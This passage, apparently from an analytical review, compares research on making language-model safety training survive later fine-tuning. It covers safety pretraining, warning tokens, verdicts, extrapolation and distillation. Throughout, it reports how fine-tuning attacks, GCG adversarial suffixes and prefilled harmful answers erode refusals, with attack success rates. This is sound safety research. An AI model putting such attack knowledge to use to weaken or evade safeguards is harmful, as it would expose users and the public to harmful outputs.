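The 8 per cent comes from the full recipe, which also put rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons into pretraining. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the token only if the 30 per cent model had the same pretraining data, and Maini and colleagues' other results suggest that it didn't. A model pretrained with all the safety text but no token had an ASR of 20.0 per cent after GSM8K, so adding the token in instruction tuning would have had to raise the ASR by 10 points. A model pretrained on raw web data ended at 38.8 per cent without the token, so adding it would only have had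 to lower the ASR by about 9 points. If the 30 per cent model did start from raw data, most of the 22-point gap could come from the other safety text, which lowered the ASR by 18.8 points without any token.

### Starting partway through pretraining

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* varies the timing more systematically. The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced SafeLM's interventions at the start, after 20 per cent of the tokens, or after 60 per cent. Each model trained only on safe text until the interventions began. Another model never received them, so it trained on safe text throughout rather than raw web data. All the models then went through the same supervised post-training and one pass over GSM8K.

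A later start also meant less safety text. If the interventions made up a constant share of the data once they began, the model that started at 20 per cent saw four-fifths as much safety text as the model that had it from the beginning, and the model that started at 60 per cent saw two-fifths. If earlier teaching always made safety last longer, or more text always did, the model with interventions from the beginning should have done best.

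With ordinary decoding, it had no clear lead. The researchers plot the attack success rates as curves and describe the best start after fine-tuning on GSM8K in three ways. It is between 20 and 60 per cent in the abstract, 0 or 20 per cent in the plot's caption, and about 20 per cent in the discussion of the fine-tuned models. Only 20 per cent fits all three. Before the fine-tuning, the models that started at 20 or 60 per cent were the safest, and the base model trained on safe text alone was the least safe.

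The researchers acknowledge that the amounts of safety text were unequal, but reply that amount can't be the whole explanation because models with more of it weren't consistently safer. This is fair, but the same argument applies equally to timing. The model that saw safety text earliest also saw the most of it, and it wasn't clearly the safest, which counts against both the rule that earlier is safer and the rule that more is safer.

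Every model with interventions still received them during the last 40 per cent of pretraining, so the experiment tests whether starting sooner adds anything but can't show whether early teaching outlasts late teaching. To compare early with late, the researchers could have given one model 120 billion tokens of the modified data at the beginning of pretraining and another the same tokens at the end.

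They suggest that a model may benefit from learning language and general knowledge first. Safety text introduced too early might teach it only shallow rules of thumb, whereas later text could build on concepts it already has. This is nearly the opposite of the lateness account, in which what a model learns first lies deepest. They present the idea as a hypothesis for future work, and the experiment doesn't test it directly.

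The best starting point is different on other measures. SafeBeam is a decoding method that discards continuations likely to lead to the warning token, and with it the earliest start was best both before and after GSM8K. SafeBeam depends on the model having learned when to expect the warning token, and a model gets more practice at this over 600 billion tokens of training than over 240 billion. An effect of timing and an effect of amount would therefore produce the same ranking here.

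The researchers also attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request to make a model more likely to comply. SafeBeam worked much better against this attack with a start at 20 or 60 per cent than at the beginning. Without SafeBeam, the starting point made no noticeable difference.

A linear probe on the models' internal representations separated safe from harmful text most cleanly when the interventions were used from the start of pretraining, especially with the warning token. These models weren't the safest under ordinary decoding, so teaching safety early may improve a model's ability to recognise harm without making it more likely to refuse. This matches the earlier finding that models can detect harm in requests they go on to answer.

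The differences between starting points could partly be luck. The error bands in the plots of attack success rates come from five samples of each model's answers, so they don't show how much a second pretraining run would have differed. Each run took six to seven days on 32 H100 processors, so researchers rarely repeat one.

### Safety verdicts in one stage or both

Li, Tang and colleagues developed a pretraining method that inserts a verdict of safe or unsafe after each short stretch of text. They compared models that learned to write these verdicts in both pretraining and post-training with models that learned to do so only in post-training. Both kinds of model remained safe after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K. As the amount of harmful fine-tuning grew, the models that had learned to write verdicts only in post-training soon stopped writing them, while the others continued for longer.

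An experimenter who stopped at GSM8K would have concluded that teaching verdicts in pretraining made no difference. The harsher test is therefore more informative, but it still relied on safeguards that only a developer who controls the fine-tuning service can apply.

They also tested every combination of stages against attacks that don't change the weights. The table shows how often each model complied. In the prefilled attack, the researchers supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer. The two GCG columns use different sets of harmful requests.

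| Verdicts taught in | Prefilled answers | GCG, AdvBench | GCG, DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% | 21.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% | 22.4% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

Post-training alone cut compliance with prefilled answers by 47 points, and teaching verdicts in pretraining as well cut it by another 10. Teaching them only in pretraining didn't reduce compliance, although it had made the base model safer. The base model with verdicts completed 2.9 per cent of harmful passages, compared with 9.9 per cent for the ordinary base model. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute the loss of this advantage to the difference between pretraining and post-training data. A model that has learned to write verdicts in web text apparently doesn't write them in a conversation unless later training teaches it to.

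When post-training did continue the habit, pretraining made the verdicts more accurate. The models with both stages recognised 91 per cent of unsafe answers, compared with 80 per cent for models with post-training alone, though they also raised slightly more false alarms. Li, Tang and colleagues found an advantage at every model size they tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But the models with post-training alone improved quickly as they grew, and the researchers suggest that larger models might need verdicts in only a later portion of the pretraining text.

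The comparison doesn't separate timing from amount. With 100 billion tokens of pretraining text and a verdict at least every hundred words or so, the model must have seen hundreds of millions of verdicts. Post-training used half of the combined English instruction and safety data that the researchers had assembled. They kept this stage small because a larger one might have hidden the effects of pretraining. As a result, the comparison shows little about how well the post-training method would work with more data.

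Minder and colleagues held the number of tokens with a training signal fixed and found that early comments improved a model's choices in moral dilemmas but not its resistance to jailbreaks. Timing may therefore matter for values but not for refusals. However, their chemistry fine-tuning didn't show that values taught early eroded more slowly.

### Twenty times as much text

Pretraining and post-training usually contain unequal amounts of safety text, as the models of Tice and colleagues illustrate. They added about 5.5 billion synthetic tokens about well-behaved AI systems to base training. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens, and 7 per cent of its examples were about safety. If these examples were of average length, they came to about 280 million tokens, so base training included roughly twenty times as much alignment text as post-training. Refusals are often short,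 so the true ratio may be higher. The midtraining-only model kept between half and four-fifths of the benefit, depending on the prompt, but even its 500 million tokens were nearly twice the amount of safety text in fine-tuning.

The elasticity argument depends on $k$, the ratio of pretraining data to alignment data. With 550 billion tokens of base training and 280 million of safety examples, $k$ is about 2,000. Counting the synthetic documents as alignment data brings it below 100. If the theorem holds, this change alone should make the model more robust, even if all the documents came last. But the documents concern deception and power-seeking while the safety examples concern misuse, so treating them as one data set is a generous assumption.

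Perin and colleagues varied the amount of safety data but kept it in the same training stage. In their main result for Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on GSM8K was 33 per cent with 22,500 safety examples and 15 per cent with 65,600. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is uncertain, because other tables in the same paper give 47 or 53 per cent for the smaller set and 11 or 15 per cent for the larger. Two intermediate sets, of 32,800 and 45,000 examples, gave 32 and 36 per cent, but the tests used only 100 harmful requests, so a difference of 4 points means very little.

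They repeated the comparison with Mistral-7B and with other fine-tuning data. The last two rows show averages over three runs of fine-tuning on the ten examples that turn a model into an obedient agent.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | ASR, 22,500 safety examples | ASR, 65,600 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 47% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 12% | 22% |
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 69% | 32% |
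| Mistral-7B | Alpaca | 80% | 69% |
| Llama-2-7B | Obedient agent | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Obedient agent | 48.3% | 36.6% |

More safety data helped both models in the Alpaca test, but the results of the other tests conflict. Mistral did worse on GSM8K with the larger set, though chance could nearly explain the difference. Chance clearly plays a large part in the obedient agent results, since the three runs of Mistral with the larger set scored 68, 0 and 42 per cent. The table supports the claim that the amount of safety data can matter at a late stage, but not that tripling it always helps.

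More examples also meant more updates. Perin and colleagues trained Llama for three passes over each set in batches of 128, or about 530 updates for the smaller set and 1,540 for the larger. The larger set may have worked because its examples were more varied, or because the extra updates moved the model further from its starting point.

Their measurements of Llama's weights fit either reading. They took the ten largest directions in the change that safety training had made to each weight matrix, and calculated how much of the total change lay in those directions before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K. This share fell from 0.43 to 0.17 when safety training used 22,500 examples, and from 0.39 to 0.22 when it used 65,600. Fine-tuning diluted the change from the larger set less, as one would expect if that change was bigger at the start.

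Li, Tang and colleagues also varied the amount of safety text within a fixed schedule, using models with 360 million parameters. They placed a verdict after every 100, 200, 300 or 1,000 words in both pretraining and post-training. Compliance with prefilled answers was 21, 27, 39 and 33 per cent, respectively. It was lowest with the most frequent verdicts, but it fell between the 300-word and 1,000-word spacings. Spacing also affects more than the amount of safety text, because a model that judges its answer every 100 words can stop sooner after a harmful opening.

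### The penalty and the distance travelled

The baseline that SafeLM beat had learned its refusals through supervised fine-tuning, without an explicit KL penalty to keep it near its base model. Its ASR still rose to 38.8 per cent after ordinary mathematics training on GSM8K. The rebound experiments had already shown that safety can collapse without such a penalty.

The strict version of the constraint explanation therefore can't account for shallow safety in general. Safety can be shallow without a KL penalty, though a penalty might make it shallower where developers use one. The loose version, that short and gentle training leaves a model close to its starting point, fits better. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, for example, uses a single pass of post-training with a low learning rate.

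But a low learning rate isn't necessary for fragility either. Li, Tang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0005 in post-training, the same as the peak rate in pretraining, and their ordinary model still complied with more than 75 per cent of harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning. The high learning rate didn't protect the model, at least over a short post-training stage and against data designed to break it.

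Low-rank extrapolation, the method of Perin and colleagues, comes closer to testing distance. It adds more of the change that safety training has already made, so only the distance grows, with no new examples and no change in the order of the training stages. That was enough to make the Llama model far more robust to fine-tuning on Dolly and on harmful examples.

Perin and colleagues suggest a geometric reason. They mapped the attack success rate (ASR) of models with slightly different weights and found that the original model sat in a narrow region of low ASR, where a small change in weights could make it unsafe. Extrapolation moved the model to a broad, flat region. The same fine-tuning then shifted its weights in the same direction, but not far enough to make it unsafe.

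The direction in which a model changes matters as well as how far it changes. Against the obedient-agent attack, the original model's ASR was 84 per cent. Adding another 0.5 times the change along the six largest directions raised it to 98 per cent, while adding another 1.25 times lowered it to 42. Doubling the change along the 100 largest directions lowered it to 7 per cent, but doubling it in every direction left it at 85. A simple rule that safety lasts longer the more a model changes would not predict these results.

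Extrapolation also shows why developers limit the distance. The model's helpfulness fell from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale from 1 to 5. Its refusals shrank to answers such as "No", and a slightly larger extrapolation produced nonsense. When Perin and colleagues fine-tuned on GSM8K with a higher learning rate, the extrapolated model was no safer than the original.

None of this varies the KL penalty. Perin and colleagues kept its coefficient $\beta$ at 0.1 in all their preference training. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same data with different values of $\beta$, then fine-tune them all the same way.

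Such a test would need care, because a weaker penalty also lowers the starting level. At the optimum of the KL-constrained objective, the log-odds of compliance are

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{after}}) = \operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{\Delta r}{\beta},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's rate of compliance and $\Delta r$ is the extra reward for a safe answer. Suppose $p_{\text{ref}}$ is 40 per cent and $\Delta r$ is 0.4. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the log-odds fall by 4 and the model complies with 1.2 per cent of harmful requests. With $\beta$ at 0.05, they fall by 8 and it complies with 0.02 per cent.

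If each step of fine-tuning then adds 0.5 to the log-odds, the first model passes 20 per cent after 7 steps and the second after 15. Halving the penalty has roughly doubled the durability, although each step removes the same amount of safety from both models. A test on 100 requests before fine-tuning could easily score both models at zero and miss the difference in their starting levels. To find out whether the penalty affects the rate of loss, the experimenter would have to match those starting levels or measure the probabilities of refusal and compliance directly.

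### Safety learned from a safety-pretrained teacher

If safety must be instilled during pretraining to last, a model with ordinary pretraining should be unable to acquire lasting safety afterwards. Shang and colleagues tried to transfer SafeLM's safety to such models through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's predictions.

The student reads a prompt from SafeLM's pretraining data and writes a continuation of up to 256 tokens. At each position, the teacher, SafeLM's base model, reads what the student has written so far and gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training then pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Researchers call this on-policy distillation, because the student practises on its own text. The full objective to be minimised is

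$$0.7\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{l} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_l \parallel q_l)\Big] + 0.3\,\ell_{\text{instr}},$$

where $p_l$ holds the student's probabilities at position $l$, $q_l$ the teacher's, and $\ell_{\text{instr}}$ is the ordinary loss on a set of instructions and answers that keeps the student useful. For students that split text into the same tokens as SafeLM, the divergence covers only the 16 tokens that the student considers most likely. If the student gives a harmful word a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that word alone adds $0.3\ln 30$, or about 1.02, to the divergence. A KL term usually ties a model to its old self, but here the same quantity draws it towards a safer one.

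The table compares SafeLM with four versions of SmolLM2-1.7B, the ordinary model. Shang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on GSM8K and averaged the ASR over four sets of harmful requests. General ability is the average score on four tests before that fine-tuning.

| Model | ASR before GSM8K | ASR after GSM8K | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM with post-training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
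| Ordinary model with safety post-training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| Student of SafeLM, practising on its own text | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |
| Student of SafeLM, practising on SafeLM's text | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| Student of a safety-post-trained model, practising on its own text | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |

SafeLM's figure needs caution because the model scores about as well as guessing on two of the four ability tests, and a weak model can seem safe because it answers everything poorly. The ordinary model and its students are easier to compare because they share a starting point and most have similar abilities. The best student learned its safety after pretraining, yet its ASR was about a third of the ordinary safety-trained model's.

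The best student's advantage over the ordinary model looks like a safer starting level rather than greater resistance to each step. On HarmBench, the only one of the four sets where the student gave any harmful answers at first, its total rose from 2 to 22 out of 320, while the ordinary model's rose from 10 to 48. The log-odds of a safe answer fell by about 2.5 for the student and 1.7 for the ordinary model, though the student's figure is rough because it started with only two harmful answers.

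The student that practised on SafeLM's text also started low on HarmBench, with 4 harmful answers, but gave 39 after fine-tuning. Students with nearly equal scores before fine-tuning can therefore score very differently afterwards. Either the better student lost safety more slowly, or it started with a rate of harmful answers too low for a test of this size to detect.

The fine-tuning was also fairly gentle. Shang and colleagues used half the learning rate of *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, which also fine-tuned models of this design on GSM8K for one pass. SafeLM ended at 0.80 per cent here, whereas Maini and colleagues' best data mixture ended at 20.0 per cent without SafeBeam. Shang and colleagues always took the most probable token when generating answers.

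The teacher and student differed more in a harsher test, in which Shang and colleagues replaced part of the GSM8K data with harmful questions and answers and measured the ASR on a different set of requests. With no harmful data, the student's ASR was 21.4 per cent and the ordinary model's was 38.4. With a tenth of the data harmful, these rose to 51.0 and 57.4, and from a fifth onwards the two were about equal. The teacher, SafeLM, had an ASR of 23.2 per cent with a fifth of the data harmful and 40.8 with two-fifths. Some of its resistance did not transfer to the student, though SafeLM's limited ability may partly account for its lower rates.

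The benefit also shrank in students from another model family. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-3-8B had an ASR of 16.7 per cent with safety post-training and 11.9 per cent with distillation from SafeLM. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 18.7 and 11.6 per cent. The Llama models split text into tokens differently from SafeLM, so the researchers first had to match up stretches of the same text. Without that step, the smaller model's ASR after fine-tuning was 23.6 per cent, higher than with safety post-training.

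Shang and colleagues then applied the method to knowledge. The teacher was a model from *Deep Ignorance* that had trained without text on hazardous biology, and the student was Zephyr-7B, which already knew the subject. The student scored 31.3 per cent on the cloze version of the biology test after distillation, and 32.0 after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The score of another copy, treated with the unlearning method RMU, rose from 28.1 to 36.3 after the same fine-tuning. So a model can learn late in training to behave as if it lacked certain knowledge, and ordinary fine-tuning need not bring the knowledge back. But these models were fine-tuned only on mathematics, which doesn't teach the missing facts, so the results don't show whether the student would resist training on biology papers as strongly as filtered models do.

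These results count against the strong form of the lateness account, under which anything a model learns after pretraining must be a thin layer. The students had ordinary pretraining and learned safety last, yet one of them kept more of it than the others. The results fit better with the view that depth depends on the content of the training signal and where in the text it applies. Distillation from SafeLM corrects the student at every position of a long continuation, including after the student has begun to write something harmful. Training on ordinary refusals mostly teaches it how to begin a response. Shang and colleagues found that distillation reduced the probability of five harmful words partway through such continuations nearly as far as in SafeLM, while safety post-training hardly changed it. However, they chose words that both SafeLM and the student suppress strongly, so the example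 illustrates the mechanism without measuring how general it is.

Correction at every position wasn't enough by itself. The student of the safety-post-trained model also received it, and did slightly worse than with no distillation. A safety-pretrained teacher wasn't enough either, since the student trained on SafeLM's text did no better. That last comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because it also reversed the direction of the KL divergence.

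In this experiment, the useful signal came from safety pretraining, but the student model didn't need safety pretraining of its own. The experiment doesn't show whether only pretraining can produce such a signal. SafeLM was the only safety-pretrained teacher of refusals that Shang and colleagues tested, and their alternative teacher had standard safety post-training, which is known to be shallow. They didn't test a teacher made safe in another way, such as Qi and colleagues' post-training, which teaches a model to start refusing partway through a harmful answer. If students of such a teacher kept their safety equally well, pretraining would be one of several sources of a good signal.

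A simpler experiment would leave out the teacher and continue training the ordinary model on SafeLM's rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, in the same quantity that SafeLM saw. Shang and colleagues already had this text because it supplied the prompts for distillation. Both models would then get the same post-training. If the ordinary model became as robust as SafeLM, the text would matter more than when the model saw it. If it stayed as fragile as before, that would be much stronger evidence for early teaching than any existing comparison of SafeLM with an ordinary baseline.
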